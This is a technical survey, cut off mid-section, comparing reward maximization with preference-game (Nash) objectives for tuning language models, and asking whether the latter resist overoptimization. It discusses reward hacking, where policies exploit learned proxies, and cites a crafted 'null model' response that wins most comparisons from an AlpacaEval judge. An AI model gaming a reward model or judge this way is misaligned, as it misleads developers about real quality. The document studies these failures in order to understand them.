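# Do preference-game objectives resist overoptimization better than reward maximization?

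## What do reward maximization and preference games optimize?

Preference tuning comes late in training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers. Human raters read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what raters pick. Comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

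In this literature, a policy is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The language model before tuning is called the reference policy, and the tuned model is another policy. The standard method turns the comparisons between responses into a score for each response and trains the policy to score highly. A newer family of methods looks for a policy that no rival policy beats in head-to-head comparison. Some researchers hope that this second objective is less prone to overoptimization, in which further training against a learned stand-in for human judgement makes the responses worse. Testing this requires stating both objectives in full and defining overoptimization in a way that fits each.

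### From comparisons to a reward

The first pipeline has to get from "raters preferred y to y′" to a number for y alone. The Bradley-Terry model does this by assumption. Every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring y equal y's reward minus the other response's reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by modeling a rater who perceives each response's reward plus random noise and picks the response with the larger sum. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the logistic formula gives exactly the probability that the rater picks y.

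To build the reward model, r̂, engineers then take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to maximize the likelihood of the recorded preferences. Liu and colleagues point out that this likelihood depends only on differences between rewards. Adding ten to every reward therefore leaves it unchanged, so the scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

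The policy π now has to do well on r̂ without straying too far:

maximize over π: E[r̂(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the reference policy π_ref, which measures how much the two distributions differ, and τ sets its weight. Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the probability of y is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/τ). This policy reweights each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Computing it exactly would require an infeasible sum over all possible responses to a prompt, so developers approximate it with reinforcement learning, most often Proximal Policy Optimization.

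### From comparisons to a game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) fits a preference model P̂(y ≻ y′ | x) instead of scoring each response separately. The model takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the first. Its only built-in constraint is that P̂(y ≻ y′) and P̂(y′ ≻ y) add up to one. The estimates don't have to rank responses on a single scale, so they can contain a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

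The step from responses to policies is an average. P̂(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response drawn from π beats one drawn from π′, over all prompts. The objective is then

maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P̂(π ≻ π′).

This describes a two-player game. One player picks a policy π, the other picks the π′ most likely to beat it, and the first player wants the π with the best chance of winning against that opponent. The players have the same options and their winning probabilities sum to one, so neither can have an advantage, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a policy (possibly a randomized one) that wins at least half the time against every other. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) calls this policy the von Neumann winner. It is also called the minimax winner or the Nash equilibrium of the preference game, and social choice theorists studied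 it decades earlier as the "maximal lottery".

The game has its own KL-regularized version, which *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) states in the same form as Munos and colleagues:

P̂(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The rival minimizes the whole expression, so the plus sign on the last term penalizes it too for moving away from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that this penalty makes the equilibrium unique. There may otherwise be several, for instance when two responses tie. In training, the current policy writes one response, an opponent writes another, and P̂'s estimate for the pair is the reward for the first response. The opponent may be the policy itself or a blend of the policy and the reference model.

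How close is a given policy to the winner? The usual measure is the duality gap, which for the game without the penalty is

gap(π) = max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) − min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

The first term is the best rival's win rate against π, and the second is π's win rate against that same rival. Since these sum to one, the gap equals twice the best rival's win rate, minus one. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is a von Neumann winner. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses the same symmetry in the regularized game, where a policy whose guaranteed payoff is within ε of the optimum has a gap of at most 2ε. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) makes a small gap the explicit goal of training. However, the gap depends on which P is used. Training can shrink it under the learned P̂, but we want a small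 gap under P*, the raters' true preferences.

### A case in which the two agree

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 0 and −1, and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. The rewards of A and B differ by one, as do those of B and C, so the better response in each pair wins with probability σ(1) = 0.731. The rewards of A and C differ by two, so A wins with probability σ(2) = 0.881.

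| Win probability | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 1) | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| B (reward 0) | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| C (reward −1) | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.500 |

The policy that always gives A has the largest average reward. It is also the solution to the game, because it wins at least half the time against any policy, while any policy that sometimes gives B or C loses to it more often than it wins. Always giving B has a duality gap of 0.462 (A beats it 73.1% of the time), and always giving C has a gap of 0.762. Wang and colleagues state more generally that the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy when a true reward exists and actions have deterministic effects. Text generation meets the second condition, since adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text.

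The two objectives agree on the top choice but on little else. With τ = 1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability, the reward objective gives 66.5% A, 24.5% B and 9.0% C, while the regularized game gives roughly 40%, 33% and 27%. The order is the same, but win probabilities lie between zero and one, whereas the rewards here span two units, so the same τ keeps the game's policy much closer to the reference policy. An experiment that runs both methods at equal τ therefore compares policies at different distances from the reference model.

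Munos and colleagues warn that reward maximization and preference optimization can disagree even under an exact Bradley-Terry model. For example, a policy that gives a response of reward 5 with probability 0.3 and one of reward −1 otherwise has an average reward of 0.8. It still wins only 48.6% of comparisons against a policy that always gives a response of reward 0, because a win counts the same however large the difference in reward. This disagreement does no harm when training can reach every policy, since both objectives then lead to the single best response. It matters when a penalty or a limited model keeps that response out of reach and training has to settle for a compromise.

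### Overoptimization of a reward model

So far we have assumed that the learned model is the true one, which is never the case in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then tracked the gold score as they optimized against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

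The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n, the gain therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The team fitted the best-of-n formula on runs with n up to 1,000 and then used it to predict a run with n up to 60,000, so the formula does more than describe the data it was fitted to.

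In its original sense, overoptimization means that the proxy's score rises while quality under the true preferences falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy drifting away from the responses on which the proxy was fitted. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Training the proxy on more comparisons raised the gold score, which stands in for true preferences, and softened its decline. The KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Their set-up leaves out any difference between what labellers mark and what people want.

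Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. The paper measures quality as the win rate against the answers in the dataset, with GPT-4 as judge. Removing the explicit reward model evidently doesn't prevent overoptimization by itself.

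The newest results, from *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), concern the amount of data. Using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the researchers found that the best attainable gold score grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by about 11%. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fits about as well. The experiments used no human labels, and they selected and reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy.

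Their theorem caps the gain at σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is here the spread of true rewards, K the allowed KL divergence and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof holds however the policy uses the comparisons, so a policy trained through a preference game on the same data would face the same cap, at least in their simplified setting, where quality is a scalar reward and a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. That second assumption is severe, since real models generalize from one response to others.

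### Overoptimization of a preference model

In a preference game, a policy has no score of its own, only a win rate against another policy, so overoptimization has to be defined in terms of win rates. One measure of a policy's true quality is its worst-case win rate under the true preferences P*, the minimum of P*(π ≻ π′) over all rivals π′, which the objective is meant to maximize. Another is its win rate under P* against a fixed comparator, such as the reference policy. A preference game overoptimizes when further training raises either win rate under the estimated preferences P̂ but lowers that same win rate under P*.

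The self-play win rate during training doesn't show whether the policy is improving or collapsing. Two responses drawn independently from the same policy are interchangeable, so P(π ≻ π) = 1/2 for every policy and every preference model, including the true one. A reward curve at least shows how far the policy has optimized the proxy.

Suppose the example also has a fourth response, D, with a true reward of −2. The reference policy almost never gives D, the data contain no comparisons with it, and P̂ wrongly puts its chance of beating each of the others at 0.9. Always giving D is then the von Neumann winner under P̂, with a duality gap of zero. Under P*, this policy beats A 4.7% of the time and has a duality gap of 0.905. Against a reference policy that spreads its answers almost evenly over A, B and C, its win rate would be about 90% according to P̂ but about 15% with raters. Against itself,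 the policy scores 50%, as it did before training. The first pipeline would also end up at D if its reward model mistakenly gave D a score of 3.

Comparison with a fixed rival exposes this failure, but it is a weaker measure than the worst-case win rate across all rivals. A policy that always gives B wins 73.1% of comparisons with C but loses 73.1% of those with A, so testing it only against C would miss a weakness that the worst-case win rate would show. No evaluation can search through all possible rivals to a language model, so experimenters have to use a few fixed ones.

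### Model, objective and source of comparisons

Arguments over the two pipelines often conflate choices that developers can make separately, including the learned model (r̂ or P̂) and the objective (an average score, a win rate against a fixed opponent, or the worst case over all opponents). For example, passing the differences between a reward model's scores through σ yields a preference model, and developers can play the game on that. They can also take a general preference model and maximize the win rate against a single fixed opponent. Munos and colleagues place Identity Preference Optimization, an earlier method, in this class. If a game-trained policy turns out better, the cause may be the more flexible model rather than the worst-case objective. Munos and colleagues say this makes a fair comparison of the two pipelines difficult.

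Developers may have a fixed dataset of comparisons, or they may be able to have raters compare the new policy's responses. Wang and colleagues assume the latter and prove guarantees for both objectives. For preferences with an underlying reward, their algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the raters' answers so far and queries the raters when those functions differ on a new response. They prove that this finds a near-optimal policy, and they prove a corresponding result for the von Neumann winner under general preferences.

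Fresh comparisons also help in practice. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling, reward fitting and policy training, with a 410-million-parameter policy and a larger model as the rater. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, most clearly when each new reward model was trained on data from all rounds so far. For most methods the gains diminished after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. These experiments used ordinary reward models, so if a study gave fresh labels to a game and old ones to a reward model, some of the game's apparent advantage would come from the labels.

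With a fixed dataset, much depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons represent the responses the trained policy would give. Response D above had no coverage. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model, given unlimited data, does not depend on which policy produced the responses, but they grant that with finite data its accuracy varies with how much was collected nearby. For a reward maximizer, the main risk is single responses that are scored too high. In a game, errors about rivals matter too, because the minimum over π′ compares the policy with every alternative, including those no rater ever saw. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) bases its argument about the limits of offline learning in such games on a response that the reference policy never gives.

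## What do proponents claim, and on what grounds?

Munos and colleagues offer an early, one-sentence statement of the hope that preference games resist overoptimization. Reviewing earlier work, they write that optimizing preferences directly, instead of a learned scalar reward, has "the potential to avoid reward hacking", in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended. They offer no theorem for this, and they ran their summarization experiments to illustrate the method, not to show that it beats reward maximization. They argue at length that preference models can represent cyclic preferences, that the equilibrium serves a divided population better, and that preference models depend less on where their training data came from.

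*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) argues that a method with no reward model is robust to noisy, intransitive and non-Markovian preferences. (Preferences are non-Markovian when a rater's judgment of a whole sequence of actions can't be broken down into rewards for individual steps.) The paper's algorithm samples several attempts from the current policy, asks an oracle to compare them in pairs, and rewards each attempt with its share of wins. The argument holds for intransitive preferences, since the method doesn't have to fit them into a single ranking. The evidence on noise is weaker. When the team flipped some of the labels in continuous control tasks, the method learned about as well as the reward-model baselines, and its advantage was that it needed no extra model.

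Swamy and colleagues allow the preference oracle to be either human raters or a preference model fitted to an existing dataset. Their main theorem bounds how far the average of the policies produced during training is from the von Neumann winner of whichever preference function the oracle supplies. That function is P* with human raters and P̂ with a fitted model, in which case the method still relies on a learned proxy, with a preference model in place of a reward model.

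A third argument is that reward functions go "stale" during training. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) warn that this happens as the policy moves away from its earlier responses, and that it leaves the reward function open to reward hacking. They instead reward a response with its expected win rate against the current policy, so the standard of comparison moves as the policy improves. But the preference function that judges the pair stays the same, and if developers fitted it to old responses, it can go stale too. In these experiments GPT-4 judged fresh responses in every round, so the results don't show how a preference model fitted to a fixed dataset would have performed.

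### The claims in 2025 and 2026

More recent papers mostly repeat the criticisms of reward models but make more cautious claims about the alternative. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) study a variant of the game in which one player answers after seeing the other's response. They repeat that reward maximization is sensitive to which comparisons the data contain, and they call the Nash solution "dataset-independent". But one limitation they list is the need for a well-specified and representative preference function, which they say can be hard to obtain for open-ended tasks.

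Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, which opens with the same complaints about reward hacking and staleness. They say the method's guarantees require a policy class that contains the ideal update at each step, and data that represent the relevant responses well enough to keep the concentrability coefficient small. Neither condition is certain for a neural network, and they state that the practical algorithm does not inherit the guarantees. This algorithm also gives up some of the generality that motivated the method. It trains on pairs of responses whose scores from an annotator model differ by a large enough margin, so the pairs for a single prompt can never form a cycle.

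Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, narrow the claim further. They agree that general preferences remove the mismatch between scalar rewards and human judgements, but object that existing Nash methods treat the learned preference model as "a fixed ground truth". A policy may then concentrate on responses whose estimated advantage is no larger than the noise. To address this, they add an adversary that chooses the preference model from a set around the estimate. This adversary would be unnecessary if the ordinary opponent already covered errors in the preference model.

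In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) disagree with the early papers. They argue that comparisons usually cover only a limited part of the possible prompts and response pairs, and that the data doesn't directly constrain the preference model outside that part. Optimization can then systematically favour responses that the model overvalues, amplifying its errors instead of averaging them out.

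### Five claims in one

The statement that preference games are more robust combines several claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| The von Neumann winner is a sensible target even when preferences contain cycles | Does the minimax target handle intransitive preferences better? |
| Wrong labels do it less damage | Does it withstand noisy or biased labels better? |
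| The worst-case opponent protects the policy | Does the opponent in the game guard against errors in the learned preference model? |
| A preference model depends less on its training distribution than a reward model does | What does each model recover from the same comparisons, and how much must the data cover? |
| The trained policy therefore overoptimizes less | What happened when models were trained with each objective? |

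The "therefore" in the last claim needs support. A target that can handle preference cycles is useful even if P̂ is perfect, but overoptimization comes from errors in P̂. If preference models were insensitive to the training distribution, they would stay accurate on unfamiliar responses and leave few errors to exploit. Whether they have this property is therefore worth examining in detail.

### Why a reward fit depends on the comparisons

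Munos and colleagues start by observing that raters only judge responses against each other, so a reward model's score for a response has to summarize how it did against the others in the data. If those others change, the score may change too, even if the response and the raters stay the same.

To make this exact, suppose that a policy π generates both responses in every comparison and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. Let r^π be the reward function that fits these comparisons best under the Bradley-Terry model. At the best fit, the derivative of the likelihood with respect to each response's reward is zero, and this condition works out to

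P*(y ≻ π) = E[σ(r^π(y) − r^π(y′))], with y′ drawn from π,

for every response y that π can give. The left side is y's true average win rate against the training distribution, and the right side is the average that the fitted rewards imply. The fit therefore gets every response's average right, though it may be wrong about individual pairs. Since the right side increases with r^π(y), the rewards also rank the responses by these averages.

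A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, and always giving A is the von Neumann winner. The average win rates, counting a response against itself as one half, depend on how often each response appears in the data:

| Average win rate | A, B and C equally common | A 45%, B 45%, C 10% |
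|---|---|---|
| A | 0.533 | 0.528 |
| B | 0.617 | 0.518 |
| C | 0.350 | 0.298 |

When A, B and C appear equally often in the data, B gets the highest reward because it beats C by such a wide margin. The fitted rewards imply that B beats A 59% of the time, but the true figure is 45%. If C is rarer, A gets the highest reward. Without a KL penalty, a reward maximizer would always give B after training on the first dataset and always give A after training on the second, even though the raters' preferences are the same in both.

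Munos and colleagues prove a general version. If the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the wrong preference probability for even one pair of responses, y and y′, then fitting to some other distribution over the same responses gives different rewards. Their proof halves the probability of every response except y′, which becomes more common. Because the old rewards give the wrong probability that y beats y′, the added weight on y′ makes their average win rate for y wrong too. The new fit must get that average right, so its rewards must differ. The theorem says that the gap between the rewards of y and y′ changes, but the proof shows only that the gap between y and some response does. This still supports their conclusion that the reward model depends on how the responses were sampled.

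Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) derive the same dependence from the training loss in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They split the Bradley-Terry loss into a constant and a weighted average of KL divergences. Each divergence measures how far the fitted probability for one pair is from the true one, and its weight is the frequency of that pair in the data. When no reward function fits every pair, training reduces accuracy on rare pairs to increase it on common ones. If the true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best fit recovers them on essentially every pair in the data, whatever the frequencies. A general preference model can therefore improve on this aspect of reward modelling only to the extent that real preferences depart from Bradley-Terry.

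### What a pairwise fit recovers

A preference model can avoid the conflict because it doesn't have to explain every comparison with one set of scores. Suppose raters prefer y to y′ with probability p and the model predicts q. Each comparison of this pair adds, on average,

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

to the log-likelihood, which is largest at q = p. More frequent comparisons multiply this term without moving its maximum. If the model can choose q separately for each pair, it therefore recovers P* on every pair in the data. In the example above, it would learn 0.55, 0.55 and 0.90 from either dataset.

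Munos and colleagues conclude that a preference model is "essentially invariant" to the distribution of its training data. They expect this to help most when developers alternate between collecting comparisons and training the policy. Developers would have to retrain a reward model from scratch after each round because the mix of responses has changed, but they could keep the preference model and update it with the new comparisons.

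The derivation is correct, but it assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit every pair, and comparisons of every relevant pair. If any of these is missing, the training distribution matters again.

The precision of an estimated preference depends on how many times raters compare the two responses. If they compare A and B 100 times and the true preference probability is 0.55, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, so the data can't reliably show which response is better. A set of 100 responses contains 4,950 pairs but only 99 independent differences in reward, so a model that treats each pair separately must estimate fifty times as many numbers as a reward model from the same comparisons. The problem is worse for long texts because raters will rarely see the same two responses twice, and the model has to infer nearly every probability from comparisons of other texts.

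That inference also depends on how flexible the model is. A real preference model is a neural network that uses the same parameters for all pairs, so improving its prediction for one pair can worsen its prediction for another. The decomposition by Pukdee and colleagues relies on a general property of the log-likelihood, so the same weighting by frequency applies to any preference model trained by maximizing it. If the network can't represent P* exactly, it too will favour the pairs that appear most often. It may well trade off accuracy between pairs less than a scalar model does, but the two then differ only in degree.

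As a last condition, Munos and colleagues state their result only for prompts and responses that the data-generating policies can produce. A language model typically gives almost any text some tiny probability, so this condition may hold formally. But a response with a probability of one in a trillion is very unlikely to appear in a million comparisons. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) states a similar condition for estimating a policy's win rate from logged comparisons. The estimate does not require the Bradley-Terry model, but the data must determine the preference probabilities on the "relevant support", meaning the pairs that the policies under evaluation would produce.

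The KL penalty in the regularized game reflects the same concern. Munos and colleagues justify it partly by cases where the preference model is more accurate on responses the reference policy tends to give. This justification would not apply if preference models were insensitive to their training data.

### A pair that nobody compared

Pásztor and colleagues give an example of a dataset that lacks a relevant pair. Three equally large groups of raters rank three responses in different orders, so that two-thirds of all raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The dataset contains comparisons of A with B and of B with C, but not of A with C.

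The Bradley-Terry fit gives A the highest reward and C the lowest. It adds the two differences in log-odds and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. A reward maximizer will always give A, but it would have given a different response if a different pair had been missing. Pásztor and colleagues contrast this with the Nash equilibrium, which gives each response a third of the time regardless of the dataset.

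However, they compute that equilibrium from the true preferences, including the comparison of A with C that the dataset lacks. A preference model trained on the same data has no direct evidence about this pair. If q is its estimate of the probability that A beats C, the von Neumann winner under the learned model depends on q as follows:

| Learned value of q | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
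| 1/3 (the true value) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| anything above 1/2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

All these values of q fit the observed comparisons equally well, so the network's estimate of q depends on its architecture, its pretraining and its other training examples. A network trained mostly on consistent rankings might well estimate q to be above one half, and then the game leads to the same policy as the reward model. The equilibrium is independent of the dataset only if the preference function is also independent of it.

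The Bradley-Terry assumption would help here if it were true. Suppose the raters had a common scale, with two-thirds still preferring A to B and two-thirds preferring B to C. They would then prefer A to C exactly 80% of the time, and the reward model would predict this without any data comparing A with C. An unrestricted preference model would have no basis for that prediction unless it had learned the pattern elsewhere. The restriction that makes a scalar model wrong about cycles also lets it generalize from some pairs to others, so the more flexible model isn't necessarily better on pairs outside the data.

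If a response appears in no comparison at all, like response D in the earlier example, neither model has this kind of indirect evidence.

### Tests outside the training data

Formenti and colleagues tested how well real preference models judge unfamiliar responses by training language models to search for their mistakes. They fitted an ensemble of preference models and used the variance of its predictions as a sign of likely error. One policy learned to write responses that the ensemble could judge consistently. Another saw each response and learned to write an alternative on which the ensemble's predictions diverged. The researchers used a synthetic oracle in place of human raters so that they could check the predictions.

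On held-out prompts, the trained policies produced a larger share of comparisons in which the ensemble's members disagreed strongly and their average prediction reversed the oracle's preference. An optimizer can therefore learn to find a preference model's mistakes without access to the true preferences. The experiments were small, though, and the policies were optimized for disagreement, whereas ordinary tuning optimizes for a high win rate. Formenti and colleagues also caution that the ensemble's members can all agree on a wrong answer, which this search would miss.

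Tsai and colleagues report that Zheng and colleagues showed in 2025 that a "null model" could reach a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with those of a reference system. The null model returned the same specially crafted text whatever the question. The judge saw both answers and did not have to reduce them to scalar rewards, yet the useless response still won most of the comparisons. Because the attackers designed the text to win, the result shows that such weaknesses exist, but not how often ordinary training would produce responses that exploit them.

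Neither experiment establishes whether pairwise models are less sensitive than scalar ones, because neither compares the two after training on the same data. A direct test would train both on the same comparisons, starting from the same pretrained network, and measure their accuracy on responses increasingly unlike those in the comparisons. It would also have to include responses found by optimizing against each model, since a model can be accurate on average and still badly overrate the few responses that optimization selects.

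## Does the minimax target handle intransitive preferences better?

When raters' preferences form a cycle, every response in it loses to another, so no scalar reward can reproduce all of those preferences. The choice of target therefore matters even if the developer knows the raters' true preferences exactly.

### Where a cycle comes from

A population can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses, y1, y2 and y3, and three types of rater. Each type has a firm preference on only one pair and picks at random on the other two pairs. Type 1 always prefers y2 to y1, type 2 always prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 always prefers y3 to y2.

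If type 1 makes up a share w of the raters and everyone else splits evenly, y2 beats y1 with probability w + (1 − w)/2. The winning margin (the probability of winning minus the probability of losing) is therefore w. The other two pairs work the same way. If the three types are equally common, y2 beats y1, y1 beats y3 and y3 beats y2, each two-thirds of the time. The ties make these raters slightly odd, but the three full rankings that Pásztor and colleagues use produce the same two-thirds cycle without ties.

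### The solution of a three-way cycle

Suppose A beats B by a margin c, B beats C by a margin a, and C beats A by a margin b, so that each letter names the response missing from the contest. A policy that gives the three responses with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C has these average margins:

- against always A: b·p_C − c·p_B
- against always B: c·p_A − a·p_C
- against always C: a·p_B − b·p_A

A von Neumann winner loses to nobody, so none of these can be negative. But if we multiply them by a, b and c in turn and add them up, everything cancels. A sum of zero with no negative terms means that all three are zero, which gives

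p_A : p_B : p_C = a : b : c.

Each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two.

Munos and colleagues give type 1 a share of 1/3 − ε and the other two types 1/3 + ε/2 each. The margin between y1 and y2 equals type 1's share, so y3 gets probability 1/3 − ε. By the same rule, y1 and y2 get 1/3 + ε/2 each. These probabilities match the equilibrium reported in the paper.

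Reward maximization favors the response with the highest average win rate. If all pairs are equally common in the data, y1 wins 1/2 + 3ε/8 of its comparisons with the other two responses, y2 wins 1/2 − 3ε/8, and y3 wins half. So y1 gets the highest reward when ε is positive, and y2 gets it when ε is negative.

| | ε = 0.03 | ε = −0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1's share of raters | 30.3% | 36.3% |
| Von Neumann winner: y1, y2, y3 | 34.8%, 34.8%, 30.3% | 31.8%, 31.8%, 36.3% |
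| Reward maximizer | always y1 | always y2 |

A six-point change in the make-up of the raters reverses the reward maximizer's choice but barely moves the von Neumann winner. Munos and colleagues take this as a sign that the equilibrium suits a diverse population better. However, some of the contrast comes from leaving out the KL penalty. At ε = 0.03 the fitted rewards of y1 and y2 differ by only about 0.06, so with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the policy that maximizes the reward objective produces y1 44% of the time and y2 24%. These probabilities swap gradually as ε changes sign, and the swap becomes abrupt only as τ approaches zero.

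Raters also don't prefer the von Neumann winner to the reward maximizer here. The winner's margin against each of the three responses is zero, so it wins exactly half its comparisons with the reward maximizer, which always gives y1. An evaluation that compared only these two trained policies would find a tie. The von Neumann winner's advantage is that no other policy beats it, whereas a policy that always gives y2 beats the reward maximizer 65% of the time when ε = 0.03.

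### A proof that the targets differ

Swamy and colleagues prove that for some preferences, neither standard reward maximization nor Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) has the von Neumann winner as its optimum. DPO is a direct alignment method that uses the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's as an implicit reward. Their counterexample has three options and a uniform reference policy. Option a beats b by a margin of 2/5, b always beats c, and c always beats a. The three-cycle rule gives a von Neumann winner that chooses a and b with probability 5/12 each and c with probability 1/6.

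For reward maximization, the proof assumes fitted rewards of 0 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. The KL-regularized policy must then produce a and c equally often, which the von Neumann winner does not. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to equally common pairs actually gives rewards of about −0.42, 0.42 and 0, but the policy still doesn't match the von Neumann winner. For any finite τ, the policy produces b most often and a least often, while the von Neumann winner produces a and b equally often.

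The DPO half of the argument compares losses. The von Neumann winner outputs a and b equally often, so under DPO's loss it predicts an even contest between them, as the untrained reference policy does. It outputs c less often than either, so it correctly predicts that b is more likely than not to beat c, but wrongly predicts the same for a against c. With a logarithmic loss, the wrong prediction adds more to the loss than the correct one subtracts. The von Neumann winner therefore has a higher loss than the reference policy at every strength of regularization. DPO's optimum cannot have a higher loss than the reference policy, so the von Neumann winner is not DPO's optimum.

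Both halves of the theorem assume the preferences are known. It shows that the methods have different target policies, but has no bearing on which method would degrade more when optimizing an inaccurate model.

### Experiments with cyclic preferences

The same team tested whether self-play finds the von Neumann winner. They combined three populations, each with transitive preferences over three options, in various proportions that made the overall preferences cyclic. With so few options, they could calculate the exact solution. Self-play came very close to it across these proportions, while the reward-model baseline typically settled on a single option. The baseline kept updating its reward model on fresh comparisons throughout, so its failure wasn't due to stale data.

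Their second task used the "Ant", a simulated walking robot, on a flat plane. The preference depended on where the robot finished. Any finishing point lost to points in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice the point farther from the centre won. By symmetry, the solution should spread evenly over all directions and stay away from the centre. During training, the robot's finishing points traced full circles with a radius of about 10.

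The policy averaged over training matches the solution, and Swamy and colleagues' convergence theorem also applies to this average. A developer who deployed the last policy might get one point on the circle instead of the whole mixture. Munos and colleagues designed their algorithm, Nash-MD, so that developers don't have to store and mix old policies. They prove that its latest policy converges to the regularized equilibrium when each response has its own adjustable probability, but they don't prove this for neural networks.

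Swamy and colleagues also tried a non-Markovian task, in which the robot had to collect as much reward as possible while keeping its total for the last quarter of the episode below a threshold. A policy that behaves the same way throughout can earn at most four times that threshold. Self-play consistently exceeded this level, while the reward-model baseline often struggled to. But the baseline's reward model scored individual steps and added up the scores, so it couldn't represent a limit on one part of the episode. Reward models for language usually score a complete response and don't have this problem, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

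In all these experiments, the learner queried the true preference function directly, so there was no learned proxy to overoptimize. The experiments confirm that self-play can reach the intended target.

### The case from social choice

Social choice theorists study the von Neumann winner, or maximal lottery, as a way to combine the preferences of many voters. If one option beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. A reward maximizer may not, as in the earlier example where B received the highest reward although A beat both B and C. The minimax target can therefore improve on reward maximization even when preferences are transitive.

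Swamy and colleagues also point to consistency properties, citing a 2016 paper by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig. One is that if two populations share a von Neumann winner, it remains one when they are merged, because a policy that wins at least half the time against every rival in each population also does so in any weighted average of them. This helps developers who pool preference datasets. Swamy and colleagues say that deterministic rules cannot satisfy all these properties at once.

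Duplicate responses are also harmless. If the set of responses contains an exact copy of C, the copy has the same wins and losses as C, so the solution can divide C's probability between the two and leave the other probabilities unchanged. With a reward fit, duplicates can change the outcome. In the earlier example, extra copies of C can move the highest reward from A to B. This property matters more for language models than for most elections because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer.

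### Distortion

Winning a majority of comparisons doesn't guarantee that users get responses they value, since a comparison shows which response a user prefers but not by how much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives each user a private utility between 0 and 1 for every response. Each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, preferring x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where a larger β makes choices less random. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the method's policy, for the worst-case population and with unlimited comparisons.

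For the preference game, they prove a distortion of exactly

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

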